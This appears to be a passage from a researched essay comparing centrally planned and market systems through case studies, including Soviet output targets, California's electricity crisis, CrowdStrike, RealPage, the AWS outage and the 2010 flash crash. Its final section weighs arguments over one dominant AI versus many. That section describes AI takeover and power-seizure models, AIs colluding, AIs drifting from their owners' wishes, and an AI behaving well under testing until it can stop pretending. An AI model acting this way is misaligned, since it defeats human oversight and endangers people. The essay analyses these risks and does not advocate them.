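| Often unstable | 2 | 3 |

In some regions, the official match was the only way to get a contract, so a student and a consultant who preferred each other couldn't abandon their assigned matches afterwards. They could still get round the system by coordinating beforehand. According to Roth, when people could act on the instability, unstable schemes worked no better than the private arrangements they had replaced.

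The two unstable schemes that survived were in the two smallest markets. Roth notes that people in a small market may feel obliged to follow the rules, even when a private deal would suit them better. This could explain why those two schemes survived, but seven cases are too few to test it. The seven cases alone are also weak evidence that stability helps a scheme survive. If stability made no difference and four of the seven schemes survived by chance, both stable schemes would be among the survivors 29% of the time.

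The American clearinghouse provides further support. In the 1970s, more married couples began looking for two posts in the same area. Its method of placing couples tended to produce unstable matches, and many couples left to find jobs on their own, while most other participants, who did not have this problem, stayed.

Roth had proved earlier that no stable procedure can make honest rankings everyone's best choice. In practice, the opportunity to gain by lying may be small. Roth and Peranson found surprisingly little in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, which studied a market that fills about 20,000 jobs a year. The opportunity is small there because each applicant interviews for only a small fraction of the jobs.

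### Why participants stay

The successful systems all combine private reports with central computation, so none is a clear case of either central control or competition.

| System | What participants report | What the centre computes | How participants can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food auctions | Bids in shares | Winners and new budgets | Decline to bid |
| American electricity markets | Bids for running their plants | Which plants run | Keep an area outside the market |
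| Kidney platforms | Patients and donors | Swaps and chains | Match patients within the hospital |
| Medical clearinghouses | Rankings | Who works where | Agree on a post beforehand |

Central computation was not enough for success. The food-bank queue and the abandoned British schemes were also centralised, but the queue assigned food without input from food banks on what they needed, and the British schemes gave people reasons to make private deals. Kidney exchange platforms can compute good matches but don't give hospitals enough reason to submit the patients and donors who would help most.

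Making participation compulsory may not keep people in a central matching system, since British students and consultants found ways around matches they were not allowed to refuse. If kidney exchange became compulsory, hospitals might still arrange easy swaps before registering the patients, unless the platform also rewarded hospitals for what those patients and donors contribute.

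## Case records of failure

Case records show how failures unfold but not how often they occur, because hardly anyone investigates a plan or a market when it works. Five disasters among 50 planned systems would be a worse record than ten among 1,000 markets, but a list of disasters leaves out the 50 and the 1,000. Planned systems and markets have both had famous disasters, so cases are more useful in pairs, where the same mechanism appears in two settings and people stopped it in different ways.

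### Rewards for the wrong result

Soviet planners gave each factory an output target, and managers earned bonuses for meeting it. Planners could not specify every product in detail, so they often set targets in simple units such as tonnes. The economic historian Alec Nove described how sheet steel, glass and paper came out too thick when the target was in tonnes.

Suppose a glassworks must produce 1,000 tonnes of glass. It can meet that target with 100,000 square metres at 10 kilograms per square metre, or with only 50,000 at 20 kilograms, which is probably less work. If planners switch the target to square metres, the factory has a reason to make glass that is too thin. Both are examples of Goodhart's law. In a market, customers would limit the problem by buying elsewhere, but Soviet customers could seldom do so because the plan assigned them a supplier and goods were scarce.

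A second mechanism was the ratchet. Planners raised the target after a good year, so managers avoided exceeding it by much. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) draws on interviews with people who had left the country to describe how managers concealed their factories' spare capacity.

Weitzman modelled this in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose planners raise next year's target by 30% of the amount by which output exceeds this year's. If a manager produces 100 extra units once, the next target is 30 units higher than it would have been, the one after that 21 units higher, then 14.7, and so on. The increases add up to exactly 100. The manager loses later everything gained now, and benefits only from receiving the bonus sooner. If λ is the share of the excess that planners add to the target and r is the manager's yearly discount rate,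 the part of the bonus that remains is:

r / (r + λ)

With r at 10% and λ at 30%, a quarter of the reward for extra output remains. Planners needed to observe a factory's output to learn how much it could produce, but acting on this information gave managers a reason to hide the factory's capacity.

Some Soviet managers falsified their production reports. Mark Harrison's *Forging Success* (2011) used Soviet archives to study this accounting fraud between 1943 and 1962. It concluded that the fraud was apparently widespread in some industries and periods, and that it commonly involved several people conspiring. The archives record only the frauds that investigators discovered, so they can't show the overall rate.

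California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 also involved false reports and badly chosen rules, but it happened in a market. According to a chronology by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2020), the market worked well until May 2000, by which time a drought had reduced the supply of cheap hydropower. Utilities bought most of their electricity at short notice. Most households paid a frozen price, so they had little reason to use less.

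A shortage makes it profitable to hold back supply. Suppose a company has ten plants that each produce 100 megawatt-hours an hour at a cost of $40 per megawatt-hour. With all ten running, the price is $50 per megawatt-hour and the company earns $10,000 an hour. If it shuts one plant and the price rises to $80, it earns $36,000. With plenty of spare capacity elsewhere, the price would stay at $50 and the company would lose the $1,000 that the tenth plant earned.

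Natural gas made the problem worse. FERC's investigation, reported in *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (Gelinas, 2003), found that gas prices at the California border had far exceeded the cost of transport. It also found that companies had misreported trades and made "wash" trades, which cancel out but leave a price or volume on record. FERC's staff concluded that one company's rapid trading had substantially raised gas prices, in a market that others wrongly assumed was too large for one firm to move.

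Those gas prices affected electricity prices. If a plant burns 10 units of gas to produce a megawatt-hour, a $5 rise in the price per unit adds $50 to the cost of that megawatt-hour. When that plant is the last one needed to meet demand, its bid sets the price for everyone, so buyers also pay an extra $50 per megawatt-hour for hydropower, which uses no gas. A gas trader could profit from a higher gas price, and a dam owner could receive the higher electricity price, without any agreement between them.

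FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) concludes that attempts to manipulate the market would have failed without the shortage, the flawed market design and inconsistent rules. In both the Soviet and Californian cases, then, participants exploited rules that a central body had written.

Early price limits applied only within California, so traders could avoid them by sending electricity out of the state and selling it back as an import. In June 2001, FERC extended its price controls to every hour of the day and to the whole western grid, and the crisis ended that summer. Falling gas prices, customers' electricity savings, and the state's long-term contracts with suppliers also helped end it.

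### Rivals with the same supplier

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors companies' computers for signs of an attack. Attackers change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike often sends customers small updates that tell the software what to look for. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the software's definitions, which listed 21 inputs to check, and its code, which supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The July update required a specific value, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. A checking program had approved the update because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

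CrowdStrike released new versions of the software itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these protections did not cover the smaller updates. If the faulty update had gone first to 1% of the affected computers, and somebody had noticed the crashes in time to stop the rest, the damage would have been limited to about 85,000 computers.

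CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many computers kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, as the company acknowledged in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*, and had to be repaired manually. About 99% of the usual number of computers were back online by July 29.

Fewer than 1% of Windows machines crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) explains that many belonged to organisations running critical services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024), a briefing for the US Congress, lists American, Delta, United, Allegiant and Spirit among the airlines that grounded flights. Bank of America, JP Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo also had problems. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies.

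Nobody had ordered these rivals to use the same supplier. Each may have made a sensible choice, but together they exposed themselves to a correlated failure. A passenger whose airline had grounded its flights could not count on a competitor to be flying. ProMarket cites an insurer's estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

Competition still left some differences between the companies. Mac and Linux computers kept working, and the companies that shared the fault had different methods of recovering from it. Most airlines had recovered after the weekend, whereas Delta cancelled more than 5,500 flights and was still having problems on Monday.

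An attacker could use the same route as a faulty update. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US government's audit office (GAO), compares the outage to the SolarWinds attack of 2019, in which intruders compromised widely used network-management software and got into several federal networks.

The landlords who used RealPage also shared a supplier, but its software allegedly harmed their tenants while working as intended. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* reports the government's allegations that landlords gave RealPage confidential data that competitors would not normally see, and that the software used this data to recommend rents. The government also alleged that some features limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers exchanged sensitive information.

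Suppose two landlords each own 100 flats, with 95 occupied at $1,500 a month. Each collects $142,500 a month. If only one raises the rent to $1,600 and loses ten tenants, its income falls to $136,000. If both raise the rent and each loses three tenants, each collects $147,200. A landlord therefore gains from the increase only if the other makes it too, and software that advises both can make a joint increase more likely.

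Estimates of the effect vary. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), put it at about $25 a month per apartment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), estimated $70 a month for apartments priced with such software, or a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been if landlords had competed. RealPage argues that the confidential data lowered rents, because the rents tenants pay are typically lower than advertised ones.

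The federal settlement, which a judge approved in May 2026, restricts the information that RealPage's software can use. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only after 12 months, and the models can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The software therefore can't respond to what the building across the street charged last week. ProPublica reports that a court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

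North Carolina is still pursuing its own claims against RealPage, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Its attorney general alleges that landlords used the company's software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. RealPage argues that the federal settlement makes the states' claims pointless, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. After the renters' separate settlement won final approval, Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (November 2026) quoted a legal expert who called it "not the final word necessarily".

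### Automation that spreads a fault

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Its October 2025 outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services rely on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database's address disappeared from the system that computers use to find it.

One program regularly drew up a plan listing the database's current addresses. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, put the plans into effect, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. On the night of October 19, the copies interfered with one another:

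1. The first copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran unusually slowly.
2. A second copy put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old ones.
3. The first copy, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use, and removed every address for the database in the region.

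The automation could not repair the empty record. Three copies protected the system if one broke down, but a slow copy that kept running could undo the others' work.

Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many servers, because it stored its records in the database. It tried to re-establish contact with all of them at once, but there were so many that the earlier attempts expired before it could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Nearly two hours after the database was working again, engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting parts of the system, which cleared the queue.

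New servers then started before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks registered the delay as a fault and removed healthy equipment from service. Engineers had to turn off the automatic removal to restore the equipment. The outage lasted about 14 and a half hours. It interrupted Amazon's own streaming services and the messaging app Signal, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

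Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies, because neither the servers nor the copies depended on the central database.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 did not require any computer to break down. A large investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500, an American share index. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the CFTC and SEC, the two federal market regulators, explain that the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It would sell 1,800 contracts if other traders had exchanged 20,000 in that minute, and 5,400 if they had exchanged 60,000.

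Heavy trading usually means that there are many buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program treated this activity as a sign that it could sell more. The regulators, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), calculated that longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought.

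The fall then spread to the shares. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes traders who bought the cheaper contracts and sold shares to profit from the difference. Such trading is normally useful because it keeps the two prices in line, but here it carried a fall of about 3% from the contracts to the shares.

The role of high-frequency traders is less clear than the regulators' description suggests. In a later version of *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. They also found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, so their ordinary behaviour was enough to add to the crash when a seller was unusually large.

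At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. More buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms had set their own programs to stop when prices moved sharply, which removed buyers while others were still trying to sell. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchange's pause helped because it stopped sellers as well as buyers.

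The traders' programs affected one another only through the market. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated during a test in July, although nobody had designed a central coordinator for them.

### How people stopped the failures

| Failure | What people did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet targets | Planners changed the targets but kept the system | Decades |
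| California electricity | The regulator limited prices across the West | About a year |
| CrowdStrike update | The company withdrew it, and customers repaired computers | 78 minutes, then about ten days |
| RealPage | A court approved limits on data | More than three years after ProPublica's 2022 investigation |
| AWS outage | Engineers limited requests and turned off some automation | About 14 and a half hours |
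| Flash crash | The exchange paused trading in the contracts | Five seconds, once the safeguard acted |

The exchange could act fastest because it had decided in advance when to stop trading. Its safeguard worked without information about who was selling or why. FERC needed evidence and a legal order, and AWS's engineers had to work out a response during the outage. Recovery also depends on how much the failure leaves to repair. After the five-second halt, traders still had money and could buy again, but someone still had to repair the crashed computers after CrowdStrike withdrew its update.

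California's electricity market and the stock exchange both needed a central authority to intervene, but not to decide what everyone should produce or buy. FERC limited prices, and the exchange briefly stopped trading. The intervention had to cover the whole market, because sellers responded to a price limit in one state by sending electricity to others, and trading firms that paused separately left the market without buyers.

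Soviet factories had no outside authority comparable to the courts where American tenants could sue RealPage and their landlords. The state set the targets and would also have had to correct them, but it relied on reports from managers who gained by hiding the truth. A 1965 reform gave sales and profit more weight than gross output, but planners still set prices and tended to raise targets after good results.

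A safeguard can also add to a failure, as AWS's health checks did when they withdrew working equipment. AWS decided to keep the checks but limit how much capacity they can remove at once. The automation behind the original fault could have caused an outage in other regions too, so AWS switched it off worldwide until engineers could correct it.

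## Arguments about one coordinating AI or many competing ones

Nobody has built an AI that could run a whole economy, or several AIs that could fight for control of one, so arguments about which would be safer rest on models and assumptions rather than observations. The stakeholders here are all of humanity, and welfare mostly means whether people survive and keep some control over their future. The disturbances are an AI with the wrong goals, a war between AIs, and people seizing the central AI for their own ends.

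Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Both a dominant AI and a democratic world government would qualify. Researchers call a future with one dominant power unipolar and a future with several multipolar. An AI is aligned with someone if it pursues what that person wants, so it can be aligned with its owner and still harm everybody else.

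### The case for one

Bostrom argued that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve, though he accepted that a singleton could also be bad. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) opposes this view but summarises the case for it. The argument is that several AIs can race, collude or reach deadlock, that each is one more thing that can fail, and that a single well-aligned system would be easier to keep safe than a crowd of systems that nobody understands. The paper replies that this is the wrong comparison. The comparison does seem lopsided, because it assumes good alignment on one side and poor understanding on the other.

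The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gave the most detailed account of how competition could go wrong, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His main story, the "production web", runs as follows:

1. Rival software companies sell AI that does managers' jobs. Firms that don't use it fall behind.
2. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow.
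3. Goods become very cheap, so nobody can prove in court that consumers are suffering. Company boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people or merely appease them.
4. People eventually realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the factories and can't shut them down. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate and governments demand better records. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries either do the same or fall into decline. The ending stays the same because competitors replace anyone who drops out, so correcting or closing one company would not be enough to prevent it.

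He does not recommend a singleton. He thinks a singleton could also cover the Earth with factories, but that competition makes this more likely. He proposes reducing competitive pressure and designing better ways for companies and countries to cooperate.

Other alignment researchers objected that an AI aligned with a firm's shareholders would warn them of the danger and work as hard to secure their oxygen as to secure steel. An AI that didn't do this would be misaligned, and the remedy would be ordinary alignment research. If the AIs are aligned, all the firms would gain from an agreement to stop, and the story doesn't explain why such capable negotiators fail to reach one.

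Critch replied that the failure to agree is the problem he was describing. Each board tells its AI to consult it less often because consultation slows the firm down, but wishes the other boards would stop doing the same. His critics answered that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. They also thought a few powerful governments could force a slowdown if their own AIs warned them honestly.

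Part of this dispute is about how much growth a firm gives up by continuing to serve people. If the firm grows by 9% a year and a ruthless rival grows by 10%, the rival is 2.5 times as large after a century, and people still have a substantial share of the economy. If the firm grows by only 5%, the rival is about 105 times as large. Critch expects the disadvantage to be large early on, while his critics expect it to be small.

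### The case for many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, that humanity is less likely to lose all its power if several AIs share power than if one AI dominates. In their thought experiment, each powerful AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity, so a single dominant AI would probably not be aligned. With 100 AIs, about ten would be aligned, and there is a 98% chance that at least five would be and could defend human interests. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

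Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. Suppose the only danger to people living among many AIs is a 1% chance each year of a war that kills everyone. After about 230 years, their chance of survival falls below the 10% they would have under a singleton. If each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, rather than 10%, the singleton becomes safer within 11 years. Better alignment therefore strengthens the case for one AI, unless it also makes war less likely.

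Supporters of a multipolar future also argue that it gives designers more than one attempt at alignment. Designers would have to align a singleton correctly the first time, since it could stop anyone from replacing it. If several AIs had similar power, the others might contain a faulty one while its designers learned from the mistake. Containing it would require defence to be roughly as easy as attack.

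*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several AIs would lose nothing by trying to seize power, every equilibrium involves some conflict. The conjecture extends a theorem about a single AI facing a united humanity.

Competition between AIs might protect people even if every AI is misaligned. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers AIs that want to acquire wealth. If people can flee to a rival, an AI has a reason not to take too much from them. A monopolist also has some reason for restraint, because it benefits from what people will produce later.

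For example, suppose people produce 100 if they keep everything, and proportionally less as an AI takes a larger share, so that an AI taking everything would get nothing. A monopolist gets the most by taking half, which leaves people with 25, while a rival that took only a tenth would leave them with 81. Thompson likewise finds that people are worse off under the monopolist than under competing AIs. But both kinds of restraint depend on people producing something that the AI can't make more cheaply without them.

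### Whether the first AI can defeat the rest

People may not get to choose between one AI and many. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between the first powerful AI, which attacks, and the second, which tries to complete a defence in time. Both take T days to become capable of acting, and the second starts L days after the first. An attack takes A days to prepare and a defence takes D days.

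The first AI can attack on day T + A, and the second has its defence ready on day L + T + D. Only one AI survives if:

A < L + D

T appears on both sides and cancels, so in this model it doesn't matter how quickly the AIs develop. The first two rows of the table use the paper's numbers, in which shortages of computing power and other resources slow both attack and defence by half.

| | Lag (L) | Attack (A) | Defence (D) | Survivors |
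|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample resources | 51 | 100 | 50 | One |
| Scarce resources | 51 | 150 | 75 | Both |
| Longer head start | 120 | 100 | 20 | One |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attack is usually quicker than defence, because an attacker needs only one weakness the defender has missed. The advantage may shift to defenders who invest enough to find nearly all their weaknesses.

In a later version of the model, the first AI can choose not to attack. If it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0, it attacks when it believes its chance of success is above 60%. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −100, that threshold rises to 80%. Additional rivals also deter it if their defences are independent. An AI with a 90% chance of defeating each of five such rivals has only a 59% chance of defeating them all, but if all five have the same weakness, its chance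 remains 90%.

Some ways of keeping several AIs in balance have drawbacks. More AI projects would shorten the first project's head start, but they would make it harder for people to agree not to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and disable them. More varied AIs would be harder to defeat all at once, but one alignment method might not work on all of them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also rule out bargaining in their model, arguing that AIs would have reasons to hide their strength and that the leader could accept concessions and attack anyway. They acknowledge that a deal might hold if the AIs had enough to gain from trading with each other.

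### Control of the centre

Even a singleton built to benefit everyone might not stay in the hands of people who want that. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, argues that people inside an organisation with ultimate power would struggle for control of it, and that the ruthless would often win and could then make their own values permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared that superintelligence could enable lasting totalitarian rule, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Bostrom saw the danger too, and *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) lists abuse of power, suppression of dissent and uniform thinking among the drawbacks he examined.

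A singleton would also remove the usual means of noticing and correcting mistakes. People would have no other system to compare it with and nowhere else to go, and it could overrule any court. It could block reforms with the same power that lets it stop a dangerous race.

Supporters of a singleton can reply that it need not be a dictatorship. It could hold elections and leave most decisions to regions or companies. But these checks work only if the people at the top can't override them, and an AI that did the work of soldiers and officials would leave fewer people able to refuse an order.

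The Foresight essay warns that nuclear powers might attack before a singleton exists if they expected a rival's AI to take over the world. It also predicts that one organisation would test its AI for deception less thoroughly than many independent groups would.

### Many AIs that act as one

In the thought experiment about alignment, if all 100 AIs run on one model, humanity is back to a single 10% chance. Models from different companies also share many errors. The research organisation Gradient Institute warns that shared errors are hard to spot, because agents that make the same mistake seem to confirm one another's answers.

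AIs with different designs could still work together against people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people need them to compete.

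A single coordinating AI would avoid most conflict but not necessarily miscoordination, because software is easy to copy and the AI would probably run as many agents. AIs with different owners can conflict even if each serves its owner faithfully, because the owners want different things.

Collusion is a problem for anyone who relies on AIs to check one another, whether inside one system or between rivals. Pricing agents have colluded in experiments without any agreement. Hammond and colleagues add that a group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. Developers who test each agent separately would miss these abilities and goals.

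### Markets with designed boundaries

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose a middle course, in which AI agents trade in markets that people design for them. They call a set of such markets a "sandbox economy" and describe it by whether people create it deliberately or it emerges as companies adopt agents, and by whether its boundary with the human economy is open or closed. They think an unplanned, open agent economy is on its way, which in practice would mean agents trading in the ordinary economy.

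An open boundary can let a crash among agents spread to people's savings and jobs, as the 2010 flash crash spread from one market to another. A completely closed one would be useless, because nothing the agents produced would reach anyone. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, with humans supervising how it is exchanged for ordinary money. Two assistants that want the same hotel room for their users could bid for it in this currency. The one that gives way would receive a payment and could spend it on something its user cares about more.

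Feeding America's internal currency, which food banks can't buy with money, shows that such a boundary can work on a small scale. But the food banks want to feed people and have little reason to attack the system, while powerful AIs may have more reason to.

The proposal has two further weaknesses. First, people with better assistants tend to get better deals, and agents that negotiate thousands of times a day could turn small advantages into large ones. Second, the boundary depends on everyone's choices. A company that lets its agents trade freely outside it may take business from companies that don't, so the boundary rules face the same competitive pressure as the safety rules in Critch's story. Enforcing them requires another central authority, which insiders could capture, although it would control much less than a singleton.

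### Where the sides part

Most of the disagreement comes down to a few questions on which people could collect evidence.

| Question | Answer that favours one AI | Answer that favours many | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can designers align an AI at the first attempt? | Usually | Rarely | How often models pass safety tests but misbehave in use |
| How much does a firm lose by keeping people in charge? | A lot | Little | Growth of similar firms with and without human approval of decisions |
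| Is attack easier than defence? | Yes | No | How quickly attackers exploit new software flaws and defenders repair them |
| Do separate AIs fail separately? | No | Yes | Shared errors and collusion among models from different companies |
| Can AIs with different owners keep agreements? | No | Yes | Whether agents keep a deal when breaking it would pay |
| Can people remove whoever controls the centre? | Yes | No | Whether courts, voters or boards have overruled the leaders of powerful AI projects |

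Results from today's systems would only partly settle these questions. A more capable AI might recognise a test and behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. The answers can also favour different arrangements. If alignment is unreliable, a singleton is likely to have the wrong goals, but if attack is also easy, a group of rivals is unlikely to last.

Whether those in charge can be removed is the hardest question to test safely. Leaders who accept a court's ruling while they depend on voters, staff and investors may not accept one when an AI can replace all three. People would find out only by trying to remove them, and under a singleton they might not get another chance if the attempt failed.
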